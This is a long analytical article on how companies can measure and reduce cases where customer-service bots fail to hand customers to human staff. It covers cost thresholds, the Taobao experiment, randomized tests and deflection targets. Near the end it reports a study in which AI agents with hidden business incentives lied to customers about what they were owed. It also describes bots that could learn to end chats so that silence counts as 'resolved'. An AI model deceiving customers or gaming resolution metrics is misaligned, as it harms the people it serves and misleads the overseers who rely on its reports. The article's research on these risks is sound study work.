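Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that used the accuracy stated in the prompt to work out the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which it hadn't trained on. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it hadn't learned to estimate its accuracy and made up a figure, usually too high.

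A support bot is in much the same position as the model without the statement, because it isn't told how likely it is to help each customer. Unlike support chats, each task had two possible answers and a fixed, known penalty for error. None of the eight models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may judge their own accuracy better, so a company should test the model it uses.

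A company can check the bot's confidence against conversations the bot handled without escalating. Suppose reviewers check 200 in which the bot put its chance of being right at 90% or more, and find that it was right in 140. Its true accuracy in such conversations is about 70%. If the bot should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 75%, these conversations should have gone to employees despite its confidence.

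The thresholds should differ by subject if the errors do. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A bot that overestimates its chance of being right by ten points on billing and underestimates it by ten on deliveries could use thresholds of 0.85 for billing and 0.65 for deliveries. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes another approach, in which the system lists the answers it can't rule out and defers if the list is too long. This could be useful when a customer writes only "it's not working" to a company with a dozen products.

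### Choosing again after every failed attempt

A support conversation usually involves more than one answer. If restarting a router doesn't fix the problem, the bot can suggest a new cable, and then a replacement router. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, treat service as a list of attempts, each with its own duration and chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. They developed the model after interviewing staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support for colleges.

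In the model, a human agent acts as a gatekeeper to more expensive experts. After each failed attempt, the agent can:

- continue with the next attempt;
- make a warm transfer, staying with the customer until an expert is free and explaining the problem; or
- make a cold transfer, dropping the customer into the expert's queue.

A warm transfer saves the expert time, and customers in the researchers' survey preferred it even when it meant a longer wait. A cold transfer lets the agent take the next customer at once. The best choice therefore depends on whether another customer has arrived and whether an expert is free. The researchers assume that agents earn a flat wage and act in the company's interest, and experiments on gatekeepers' pay have tested this assumption.

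In more than 95% of randomly generated cases, the best policy was a simple threshold. At a given level of congestion, if it is worth transferring a customer after one failed attempt, it is worth transferring after every later one. With a small waiting room added, agents did nearly as well as possible by transferring customers whenever the room was half full.

The bot has fewer options. BlackBeltHelp's developers program a limited number of attempts. The model's bot makes all of them before a cold transfer, because its time costs the company almost nothing. The company chooses how capable to make the bot by weighing development costs against the cost of employees. Across 12 combinations of wages and development costs, the most profitable bot solved from 21% to 90% of requests, and in one case the company was better off without a bot. A single containment target for every company would make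 little sense in this model.

Adding a bot could also improve human agents' service. In one scenario, a company without a bot earned the most, 1.70 per period, by having its agents transfer every customer after one failed attempt. Adding a bot raised the profit to 2.40. With some customers using the bot, the company could earn 2.70 by having the same agents stay with their customers until they solved the problem.

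The model can represent late escalations but not missed ones, however, because it assumes that every customer admitted stays until the problem is solved. Their dislike of waiting and transfers affects only whether they choose the bot in the first place, whereas real customers can also leave halfway.

Suppose 1,000 customers go through a bot's three attempts, which work 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and 10% of those still unhelped leave after each failure:

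| Attempt | Customers who try it | Solved | Left without help | Still there |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 40 | 360 |
| 2 | 360 | 108 | 25 | 227 |
| 3 | 227 | 23 | 20 | 184 |

If the bot transfers customers after two attempts, 227 reach an employee. With a third attempt, only 184 do, and containment rises from 77% to 82%. Nearly half of that gain comes from customers who gave up. The third attempt costs the company almost nothing in computing, so a developer who looks only at labour costs has good reason to include it.

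### Correct answers that don't help

All these calculations depend on what it means for the bot to be "right". In the earlier example of the £180 hotel hold, the bot's confidence in its answer could have been 99%, far above any threshold discussed here, and the customer still couldn't pay the rent. Similarly, a bot may correctly determine that a stolen card should be blocked but be unable to block it.

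A company can partly fix this by defining *p* as the chance that the customer's problem gets solved, instead of the chance that the answer is accurate. This is harder for the bot to estimate because it depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a refund arrives. It also leaves out customers who want a person for their own reasons. If the bot refuses their requests, consumer advocates would still count those refusals as missed escalations.

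A bot's low confidence can also be a poor reason to hand over. If a customer asks when a postal strike will end, the bot can't be sure, but neither can an employee. Learning to defer leaves this question with the bot, because *p* and *q* are equally low and a handoff would only add to the cost.

### Costs that customers bear

A company that uses the threshold will start with its own costs, but much of the cost of a wrong answer falls on the customer. Suppose an escalation costs the company $7.50 and an error costs it $10 in repeat calls and lost business. The threshold is 1 − 7.5/10 = 0.25, so the bot in the three-group example should keep every conversation, including those it gets wrong half the time. If an error also costs the customer $50 in lost money and time, the total cost is $60 and the threshold rises to 0.875, so the bot should keep only half of the conversations.

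The company saves $21,500 a month by ignoring its customers' costs. Its bot makes 1,600 more errors, which cost customers $80,000. The company has not miscalculated, and by its own figures it has no missed escalations.

Some errors save the company money. If a bot wrongly refuses a $60 refund and the customer gives up, the company keeps the $60. Fines and lost customers bring the company's costs closer to the full cost, but only when someone notices the error. The cost also varies with the subject, which is why reviewers give fraud a higher severity weight. A company should therefore use a higher ratio for a disputed payment than for a question about opening hours.

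A company can also manipulate the price of labour. When queues are long, an escalation delays other customers, and that delay can reasonably be counted as part of its cost. If an error costs 10 units and a long queue raises the cost of an escalation from 1 unit to 3, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The 3,000 middling conversations are then no longer counted as needing a person, although the customers' problems are no easier. A company could therefore reduce its measured missed escalations by cutting staff. Pricing an escalation at what it would cost with adequate staffing prevents this.

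### Good decisions that end badly

Even with fair prices and accurate probabilities, the bot will sometimes be right to keep a conversation and then give a wrong answer. In the example with 90% containment and a cost ratio of 4, the 9,000 contained conversations divide as follows:

| | Bot was right | Bot was wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold, so right to keep | 7,150 | 850 | 8,000 |
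| Below the threshold, so wrong to keep | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,650 | 1,350 | 9,000 |

The bot missed 1,000 escalations, judged by what it could have known beforehand. A reviewer who looks for bad endings will find 1,350, and only 500 conversations appear in both counts. The 850 errors above the threshold did real harm, but preventing them would have meant handing over all 8,000 conversations above it, which would have cost more than it saved. The 500 answers below the threshold that happened to be right did no harm this month, but it would be unwise for the company to expect the next 500 to turn out as well.

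The company has to change the escalation rule or drop its target to reduce the 1,000, while reducing the 850 requires a more accurate bot or a better way to tell which of the middling conversations will go wrong.

A fair count of missed escalations has to use the best estimate that someone could have made from the information available during the chat, not just the bot's own estimate. Suppose the bot can't tell easy conversations from hard ones and gives every customer the same estimate, 0.815. That equals its average accuracy, so its confidence is correct overall. It is also above 0.75, so the bot never escalates, and by its own estimates it has missed nobody. But sorting the conversations by subject might have shown that 2,000 customers had only an even chance of a right answer.

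## The view that only a comparison with human handling reveals a miss

A bot's low chance of helping a customer is a reason to hand the conversation to an employee only if the employee has a better chance. On the fifth view, a contained conversation was a missed escalation only if an employee would have handled it better. No escalation was missed if a customer left angry about a refund that an employee would also have had to refuse. But a conversation that left the customer happy was a missed escalation if an employee would have noticed that the company owed the customer more.

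This definition closely matches the reason companies offer escalation, which is to get some customers a better result. In the case of the £180 hotel hold, which the reviewers disagreed about, it counts the customer's hardship only if an employee could have done something about it. But each conversation happens only once, so if the bot keeps it, nobody sees how an employee would have handled it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies it to systems that pass some cases to people, where the human's result is missing for every case the system keeps.

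A transcript of a bot's conversation can't show how the customer would have fared with an employee. But a company can assign similar groups of customers to the bot and to its employees, and compare how the groups fare on average.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba made such a comparison on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reported the results in May 2026, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent and take over when necessary, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent dealt only with standardized requests, which made up 5.8% of chats, and its supervisors handled the rest as before.

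Alibaba labelled these AI-eligible chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare chats handled by the agent with the same kind of chat handled by people. They measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days, and how the customer rated the chat from 1 to 5. Overall, customers made contact again after 43% of chats. They rated only 17% of chats, and the average rating was 3.57.

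Introducing the agent had these effects:

| | Duration | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All chats | −3% | +0.3 | +0.055 |
| AI-eligible chats | −15% | +2.3 | −0.412 |
| Chats that humans handled throughout | −2% | +0.2 | +0.091 |

The changes in repeat contact are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the rating change for all chats. The researchers conclude that the agent had limited effects on whether customers got their problems solved. That may slightly understate the effect for the AI-eligible chats, where the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 5 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points, or one extra returning customer in 40.

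The gain in the last row went to customers who never dealt with the agent. With some of their work automated, the supervising workers switched away from these customers' chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. The gain was only 0.091 points, but these chats were 94% of the total, so it outweighs the much larger drop in the other 6% by more than three to one. This complicates the fifth view, because an employee might have done better with a particular chat, but only by paying less attention to another customer's.

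### How the agent's chats compared with human ones

The researchers also divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended. A monitoring algorithm could call in the supervisor because a request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional one). Supervisors could also step in before the algorithm did. The table compares each group with similar chats that a human handled from the start:

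| | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 | −0.007 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 | −0.858 |

(The paper gives the last change in duration as −64.6%, but that is a change in the logarithm, which corresponds to about −48%.)

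Technical escalations worked well. The chats took longer than those handled by a human from the start, but customers were no more likely to come back and gave almost the same ratings.

Any missed escalations must be among the 3,874 contained chats, meaning those without an escalation. The agent did about as well as a human on repeat contact, in roughly half the time, which suggests few misses. However, the ratings suggest that customers would have been much happier with a human. The researchers think this gap in ratings probably reflects the agent's style of communication rather than its ability to solve problems. If they are right, a human would have made these chats more pleasant without solving more problems.

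Whether that makes these chats missed escalations depends on what the company means by "better". A luxury hotel might reasonably count them when a parking authority might not. The company should choose its measure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the one that favours its bot. The ratings are also weak evidence, since only 16% of the chats in this comparison were rated.

### Escalations that come too late

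Emotional escalations had the worst results, even though a person took over every one. These customers' ratings were about as low as those of customers who never reached a person. In the two-by-two table, their chats would still count as right escalations.

The likely explanation is that help came too late. Emotional escalations tended to happen near the end of a chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, while the other two kinds came much earlier. When supervisors stepped in before the algorithm did, ratings fell less and repeat contact may have fallen, although the evidence for the second effect is weak.

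Workers also put less effort into the late escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model used to rate the chats classified 44% of the workers as proactive after an emotional escalation and 58% after a technical one. By its ratings, workers also asked for less information and offered weaker solutions after emotional escalations, but showed about as much empathy. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to win back a frustrated customer, so they try less. That is plausible, but frustrated customers may also write less, leaving the worker less to answer. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for workers who take on these chats, and an algorithm that detects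 frustration earlier.

Debt collection provides stronger evidence that a late handoff can do lasting damage. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for four days before human callers took over, and others to human callers throughout. By the fourth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the borrowers with AI callers. Human callers closed most of the gap within a week, but 0.7 points remained a year later. Borrowers who had started with AI were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late on each of the next 12 monthly payments.

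A bad start with a human didn't have this effect, as borrowers whose first call came at the weekend or from an inexperienced caller soon caught up with the others. The AI callers dated from 2021 and 2022, followed scripts and had obviously synthetic voices, so a modern bot might do less harm. Borrowers who are avoiding a lender also differ from customers who want help. But the lender assigned the delay at random, so harder cases can't explain the lasting gap.

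A company can show late escalations by splitting the "right escalations" cell of its table into timely and late ones. At Taobao, 13% of escalated chats were emotional escalations. If the same share of the hypothetical company's 1,400 right escalations came too late, only about 61% of the 2,000 customers who needed a person got one in time, instead of the 70% in the original table.

### Why the comparisons by escalation type are weaker

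Alibaba randomly assigned workers, so the comparison of all AI-eligible chats is fair. It couldn't randomly assign types of escalation, because nobody knows at the start of a chat whether the customer will become frustrated with the AI agent. The control workers' chats had no AI agent, so they had no escalations to compare.

The researchers instead paired each of the agent's chats with a control chat that looked similar at the start. They matched on twelve variables covering the customer, the worker and the chat. These included the subject, the worker's past performance, and a language model's scores for how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

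But customers who look alike at the start can still differ. Two people might both write "Where is my refund?", though one is curious and the other needs the money by Friday. The second is more likely to end up in the emotional group, and would probably have given an employee a lower rating too. Some of the 0.928-point drop may come from customers who were harder to satisfy rather than from the late handoff.

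In the group with no escalation, the same problem probably biases the comparison in the agent's favour. These customers didn't ask for anything too difficult or show enough frustration to trigger the algorithm. Their matches in the control group must include some who would have been escalated if they had been talking to the agent. With a fairer comparison, the agent's repeat-contact result might be somewhat worse than the human one instead of about equal.

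### A direct test

A company can avoid this problem by randomizing the conversations in which it suspects misses:

1. The bot applies its usual rules for handing over.
2. Whenever it would keep a conversation, the software sends it to an employee anyway with a small, fixed probability.
3. The company tracks both groups in the same way, for example through repeat contacts on every channel and a check that promised refunds arrived.
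4. It compares everyone the software assigned to an employee with everyone it left with the bot.

The comparison has to include customers who gave up while waiting for an employee. If the company leaves them out, it compares the bot's customers with an unusually patient group and ignores a disadvantage of human service.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a trial of an AI sales agent run by the company that sells it, used two rules that a support test should copy. First, returning visitors kept their original assignment. Without that rule, a customer could get an employee on Monday and the bot on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which had solved the problem. Second, the comparison with human staff covered only visitors who first arrived during staffed hours, because outside those hours a visitor assigned to a person would have reached only a message form.

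The company can test for late escalation by randomizing later in the conversation. For example, after the bot's first failed answer, the software could send half of the customers to an employee at once and leave the other half to the usual triggers. If the customers sent at once fare better, the usual triggers are too slow.

The size of the test depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. If customers return at rate *p*₁ after human handling and *p*₂ after the bot, each group needs about

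7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Taobao's figures give an idea of the scale. The table assumes that 43% of customers return after human handling and that an employee actively spends 248 seconds on each chat, which was the average there.

| Repeat contact with the bot | Difference | Conversations per group | Employee time |
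|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 49% | 6 points | about 1,080 | 74 hours |
| 45% | 2 points | about 9,700 | 668 hours |

At Microsoft's estimate of $5 to $10 a call, the handoffs would cost $5,400 to $10,800 in the smaller test and $48,500 to $97,000 in the larger one. A company that finds no difference in the smaller test can't rule one out, because a difference of 2 points would be easy to miss. Among 8,000 contained conversations a month, that difference would mean 160 more customers coming back.

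The groups don't have to be the same size. Conversations that stay with the bot take no extra employee time, so a company can use all of them for comparison and hand over fewer. The hypothetical company could detect a 6-point difference in one month by handing over about 580 of its 8,000 contained conversations, which would take employees 40 hours. To detect a 2-point difference while handing over 10%, it would need almost seven months and about 5,350 handoffs.

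### How many customers a person would have rescued

Suppose the company runs the test and counts a conversation as a success if the customer doesn't come back. Employees succeed with 57% of customers and the bot with 51%. The share of contained conversations that were missed escalations could be much higher than the difference of 6 percentage points.

Employees also fail some customers whom the bot would have helped. An employee may misremember a policy, or the customer may give up in the queue. These failures cancel out some of the rescues:

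difference in success rates = share only a person would have helped − share only the bot would have helped.

The share a person would have rescued is therefore at least 6%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the upper limit as well, which is the human success rate or the bot's failure rate, whichever is smaller. Here it is 49%. The following three patterns would all produce the same test result:

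| | Employees never fail where the bot succeeds | Successes are unrelated | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both would succeed | 51% | 29% | 8% |
| Only a person would succeed (missed escalation) | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| Only the bot would succeed | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| Neither would succeed | 43% | 21% | 0% |

The 6% figure is exact only in the first pattern, and few companies have employees that good. The last pattern is just as unlikely, since some problems are easy for everyone. A larger test wouldn't show which pattern is right, because no customer gets both treatments. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) makes the same point about outcomes in general, that separate data on each treatment usually can't show how the outcomes under the two treatments are related.

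Some customers may have lost out even if the difference is zero. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half of users click, whichever version is shown. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made one half of users click and stopped the other half from clicking. Likewise, if 43% of the customers in Taobao chats without an escalation would have come back under either kind of handling, a human could have got a better outcome for anywhere from 0% to 43% of all customers in those chats.

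Kallus shows that a company can narrow the range by dividing customers according to traits it already knows. Suppose half of the contained conversations in the test are about billing and half are about deliveries:

| | Success with a person | Success with the bot | Share a person would have rescued |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Billing | 40% | 24% | 16–40% |
| Deliveries | 74% | 78% | 0–22% |
| Both | 57% | 51% | 8–31% |

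The overall success rates haven't changed, but the range has shrunk from 6–49% to 8–31%. For 8,000 contained conversations, that means between 640 and 2,480 missed escalations, which is still a wide range for a figure a manager may want to report every month.

It is still precise enough to decide what to hand over. The test provides the estimate that the cost rule in the previous section needed, of how well employees would do with conversations they never see. Employees succeed 16 percentage points more often than the bot on billing, so handing over is worthwhile if an error costs more than 6.25 times as much as an employee's time. Deliveries should stay with the bot, which does slightly better on average. Up to 22% of those customers might still have been better off with a person, but unless the company can work out which ones, it can't help them without making others worse off.

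### Cost, ethics and high-risk cases

The test is easier to justify than many experiments because it only adds human help. Customers who would have reached an employee anyway still can, but they may wait longer because the extra handoffs join the same queue. A company should therefore set a limit on waiting times in advance and pause the test if waits exceed it. The reverse experiment, in which the bot keeps some customers it would normally hand over, could measure needless escalations, but it is much harder to defend because it would withhold help from people who probably need it.

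Companies should leave some conversations out of any random draw and always send them to an employee, such as when a customer reports a stolen card or a threat to their safety. In Tannenbaum's trial, a similar precaution limited the AI on financial advice sites to explaining services and booking consultations, so it could not recommend investments.

A random test is also poor at finding rare but serious failures. If the bot fails to recognize a fraud in one of every 1,000 contained conversations, a group of 1,080 will include about one such case, and whatever happens to that customer will barely change the difference in average repeat contact. Trained reviewers searching for specific warning signs are more useful for these cases than a comparison of averages.

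Simulated customers are another option. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered trial due to run from March to October 2026, uses hired students to play customers from scenario cards and compares AI with human agents. A company could give the same card to both, which would come closer to showing how each handles the same conversation. It could also write cards for fraud and hardship, and replace the students with language models, as Atreya and colleagues did in their test at NatWest. But a student playing a customer whose rent is due on Friday may be more patient than someone who is really in that position.

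Palomba and colleagues suggest a method for companies that can't randomize because it would be too costly or unethical. If the bot hands over to an employee whenever its confidence is below 0.75, the company can compare conversations just below that threshold with those just above it. The two sets should be nearly alike, except that employees handled the first and the bot handled the second. If nothing else changes at the threshold, any sudden jump in success there is probably due to the employees.

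Choi and colleagues used this method in addition to their randomized experiment. The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers and moved larger ones to humans within six days. Comparing debts on either side of the 300-yuan cutoff, they found that AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less after about a month and 5 points less after a year.

The method requires almost no extra work, because the company has already made the handoffs. But it measures the benefit of human handling only near the confidence threshold. It can show that the bot should have handed over more conversations at a confidence of 0.76, but not how often an employee would have helped a customer after the bot gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99.

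## Do deflection targets cause missed escalations?

A deflection target affects customers only if somebody changes the bot, the steps around it or the staff behind it to meet the target. Some changes make the bot better at solving problems, and others just make employees harder to reach. In experiments, human workers who lose pay for transferring customers transfer fewer of them, including some they should transfer. Targets could plausibly have the same effect on bots, but nobody appears to have published a direct test.

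### Six ways to meet a target

Suppose managers at the hypothetical company ask for 88% containment instead of 80%. Each of these routes to the higher figure would leave a different trace in the company's data:

| Route | What changes | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Lower handoff threshold | The bot hands over when its confidence is below 60%, instead of 75% | Handoffs disappear only where confidence is between 60% and 75% |
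| Prompt wording | The instructions tell the bot to try everything before offering a person | Offers of a person fall on most subjects from the same day, even where answers haven't improved |
| Extra steps | The bot asks for details or suggests an article before each transfer | As many customers ask for a person, but more leave before reaching one |
| Training | Developers train the bot on conversations marked "resolved" | The change arrives with a new version, and silent departures rise faster than confirmed solutions |
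| Thinner staffing | Fewer employees take transfers | The bot starts as many transfers, but more customers give up in the queue, mostly at busy hours |
| Payment per resolution | The vendor earns more when the bot keeps a conversation | Billed resolutions rise after the contract starts, but resolutions that reviewers confirm do not |

A lower threshold is the easiest to investigate because the company knows which conversations it affected. Reviewers can read a sample of the conversations where the bot's confidence was between 60% and 75% and see how many needed a person.

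The effect of a prompt is harder to predict because models respond differently to the same wording. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let Qwen3.5-9B reason at greater length without mentioning costs, its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less and kept too many cases. A company's transfers could therefore fall after an upgrade even if nobody had set a deflection target.

Extra steps include the "request deflection" that Vonage teaches. To judge them, the company has to count how many customers leave at each step.

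Training a bot to resolve more cases is risky if "resolved" includes everyone who went silent, since the bot could learn to write replies that end conversations. But training a bot to answer more often doesn't have to make it worse. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes an agent trained with penalties for unsupported statements and for other errors that professional assessors had found, such as ignoring a customer's frustration. The agent went from answering 78.2% of cases to 89.3%, while the share of its answers with a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. That is about 24 fewer hallucinated answers per 1,000 cases, even though it answered more of them. The figures don't show whether the agent kept anyone it should have handed over.

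Thin staffing affects bots and people differently. *Gatekeepers at work*, a study of a maternity unit, found that midwives with more patients referred more of them to specialists. A bot doesn't get tired or busy, so thin staffing instead lengthens the queue of customers it has already tried to transfer. A manager who sees that queue may then have the bot transfer fewer people.

A vendor paid per resolution has a reason to count resolutions generously, especially if the billing rules treat a customer's silence as a resolution. The best comparison would be between similar companies that use the same bot, some paying a flat fee and others paying per resolution.

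Companies often make several of these changes at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. They have little chance of doing so without a dated record of every change to the prompt, threshold, model and staffing.

### What penalties do to human gatekeepers

Before language models, researchers studied the same issue in human gatekeepers, who either solve a customer's problem or refer the customer to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which the gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems. The company wants the referral rate that makes the best use of the gatekeeper's and the specialist's time, but only the gatekeeper can see how complex each problem is.

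In the model, a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always give the company the best result, and the bonus may also have to depend on the number of customers served. The referral rate doesn't measure which customers are referred. If one gatekeeper refers the 20 hardest cases out of 100 and another refers the 20 rudest customers, they have the same rate and earn the same bonus. Gatekeepers also differ in ability, so a rate that suits one may be too low for another.

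Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, tested how people respond to a penalty for transferring. Their first experiment had 273 online participants, who earned 100 points for each request they solved. It worked as follows:

1. The participant made a first attempt, which took 10 units of time and worked half the time.
2. If it failed, the participant could make a second attempt, which always worked but took between 15 and 35 units, or transfer the request and start the next one.
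3. Some participants lost 10 points for each transfer, while the others lost nothing.
4. The round ended when the participant had used up 200 units of time.

A penalty makes transferring less profitable, so participants should transfer less. To see whether they overreacted, the researchers compared situations in which transferring had about the same advantage after subtracting the penalty. For example, with no penalty and a second attempt of 25 units, always transferring earned 5 points per unit of time and never transferring earned 4.44. With the penalty and a second attempt of 30 units, the figures were 4.5 and 4. Transferring paid 12.5% more in both cases, but participants with the penalty did it less often:

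| Advantage of transferring | Transfer rate without penalty | Transfer rate with penalty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earns 12.5% more | 65% | 55% | −10 |
| Earns 10–12.5% less | 36% | 29% | −7 |
| Earns 24–25% more | 68% | 66% | −2 |

After adjusting for the difference in pay between the two choices, the researchers estimated that the penalty, worth only one US cent, cut transfers by 14.4 percentage points. Dislike of losses explained only part of the effect. They think the more complicated pay scheme also led people to use a mental shortcut, avoiding transfers because transfers cost something. This fits the last row, where the right choice was more obvious and the gap nearly disappeared.

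Overall, the penalty didn't significantly change how often participants made the more profitable choice, which was 65.6% of the time without it and 67.1% with it. The extra reluctance to transfer led to more missed transfers in the first row and prevented needless ones in the second.

The experiment probably understates the harm a missed transfer can do, because a second attempt always solved the problem. A participant who kept a request too long wasted time but never left a customer without help.

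A bank's call centre prompted the research. Its managers found that some employees transferred 3.8% of calls about access to online banking, while others transferred 36.9%. In April 2018, the managers introduced a new scorecard that affected bonuses and shifts. Each call started at 80 points, and the employee could earn up to 20 more for finishing quickly and lost 20 for transferring (Hathaway, 2022). A quick transfer could therefore score 80, the same as a slow solution, while a slow transfer scored 60.

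In the six months after the change, the median employee's transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%, and the reduction lasted for well over a year. There was no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the fall. Nobody measured the effect on customers. Based on their experiment, Hathaway and colleagues suspect that transfers "may have fallen too much". The scorecard results clearly show that managers can change how often employees transfer, but not how many of the lost transfers were needed.

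### When missed escalations are profitable

In Dukes and Zhu's (2019) model, from *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, first-level staff can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to go to the trouble of reaching a manager. Some customers decide it isn't worth it, which can increase the company's profit. This company has no wish to fix the problem, whereas one that overreacts to a target by mistake would, in principle, want to.

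Suppose a company owes 600 customers $20 each and another 400 customers $80 each. Only a manager can pay them, and reaching one costs a customer $25 in time and annoyance. The 600 give up, while the 400 persist and get their money. The company pays $32,000 instead of $44,000, saving $12,000. Customers lose that $12,000, plus $10,000 in time and annoyance for the 400 who persisted. If a bot did the first-level work, the 600 would count as contained.

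The researchers also interviewed call-centre managers as part of a study of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. According to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), their account for general readers, most of the companies had at least two levels of staff. One Indian call centre, which served a seller of language courses, forbade first-level staff to offer refunds. Customers who insisted on a refund had to ring the US headquarters during business hours.

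This arrangement also screens out some false claims, because a customer who is lying may not want to go to the trouble of proving a laptop is defective. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the research, companies that rely on long customer relationships tend to use fewer levels and offer more compensation, but probably charge higher prices to cover the cost. The incentive to frustrate people should be strongest where customers have few alternatives. The interviews show that companies have the structure described in the model, but not how much of their profit comes from customers giving up.

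Dukes and Zhu's model concerns human staff, but a company could test one of its predictions with a bot. If customers give up because of the trouble involved, those with small claims should give up more often. The company could compare how often customers with $20 and $80 disputes leave after asking for a person. This could also reveal unfairness, since some groups of customers may find it harder than others to persist.

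### What changes when an algorithm decides

A bot doesn't earn a bonus, so it might seem to avoid the problem that Shumsky and Pinker described. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses when a company should let an algorithm decide who sees a specialist. A human gatekeeper can notice things that aren't in the data, such as hesitation in a customer's voice. But the company can't check those impressions, so the human can route customers out of self-interest. Using an algorithm removes both the self-interest and the extra information.

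The paper approximates the choice with a formula. The algorithm is better when

|*a*| > *c*(*v*)√*v*,

where *a* is how far the human's incentives distort the decision, *v* is the variance of the information that only the human has, and *c*(*v*) adjusts for how many customers are borderline cases under each arrangement. The square root puts the lost information on the same scale as the distortion. Bad incentives therefore favour the algorithm, while customers whose needs are hard to capture in data usually favour the human.

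This comparison assumes that the algorithm serves the company's real goal. If its developers tune it to meet a deflection target, the target again distorts decisions, now in every conversation instead of one employee's calls. It's also less clear what information a language model lacks, since it can ask follow-up questions and notice what customers write about their circumstances. But it still can't use facts outside the conversation and the records it can access.

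The paper also considers having an algorithm screen customers before a human gatekeeper sees them. This reduces the number of customers who should have gone to a specialist but didn't, though it doesn't reduce needless referrals. A company could put a similar check in front of a support bot, so that a report of fraud bypasses the bot and goes straight to an employee.

### The closest tests on language models

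An ideal experiment would give the same support agent different deflection targets, either in its instructions or through training, and count how many customers it failed to escalate when it should have. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest one tests whether models will lie to customers for a company's benefit.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers 18 models and 112 cases in areas such as refunds, insurance and debt collection. The researchers asked each model a neutral question to check that it knew what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business reason to prefer a different outcome, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a customer played by another model. On average, the models made false claims in about 24–25% of the cases where the customer was in the right. When the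 researchers instructed them to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the figure was about 69%.

The models varied widely around the average. When given only the business reason, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never made a false claim in the scored cases and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the time. The same commercial instruction could therefore be nearly harmless or dangerous, depending on the model.

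Successful lies would be hard to find in a company's records, because a customer who believes a false refusal has no reason to ask for a person or come back. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to simulated customers with little initial trust in the agent worked, compared with 58% of lies to those with a lot. These customers followed the researchers' rules about trust, so real ones may be more or less suspicious.

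The researchers also trained some smaller open models to favour the company and found no significant increase in lying. That is mildly reassuring about training on company-friendly outcomes, but the training runs were small. The more important limitation is that the agents had no way to hand a customer to an employee, so the experiment doesn't measure missed escalations. It does show that commercial pressure alone can change how some models treat customers.

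Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, test a different effect of pressure. They simulate a company with five service agents that can each compensate the same customer, vary the pressure on the agents to perform, and check whether the agents' combined payments exceed the company's limit. If agents under pressure overpay customers to keep them happy, that is close to the opposite of what Dukes and Zhu describe, so the effect of a target probably depends a lot on what it rewards.

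### Klarna's change of direction

People often cite Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, as proof that automation can go too far. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. It said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. By May 2025, according to CX Dive, Klarna was reporting a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch.

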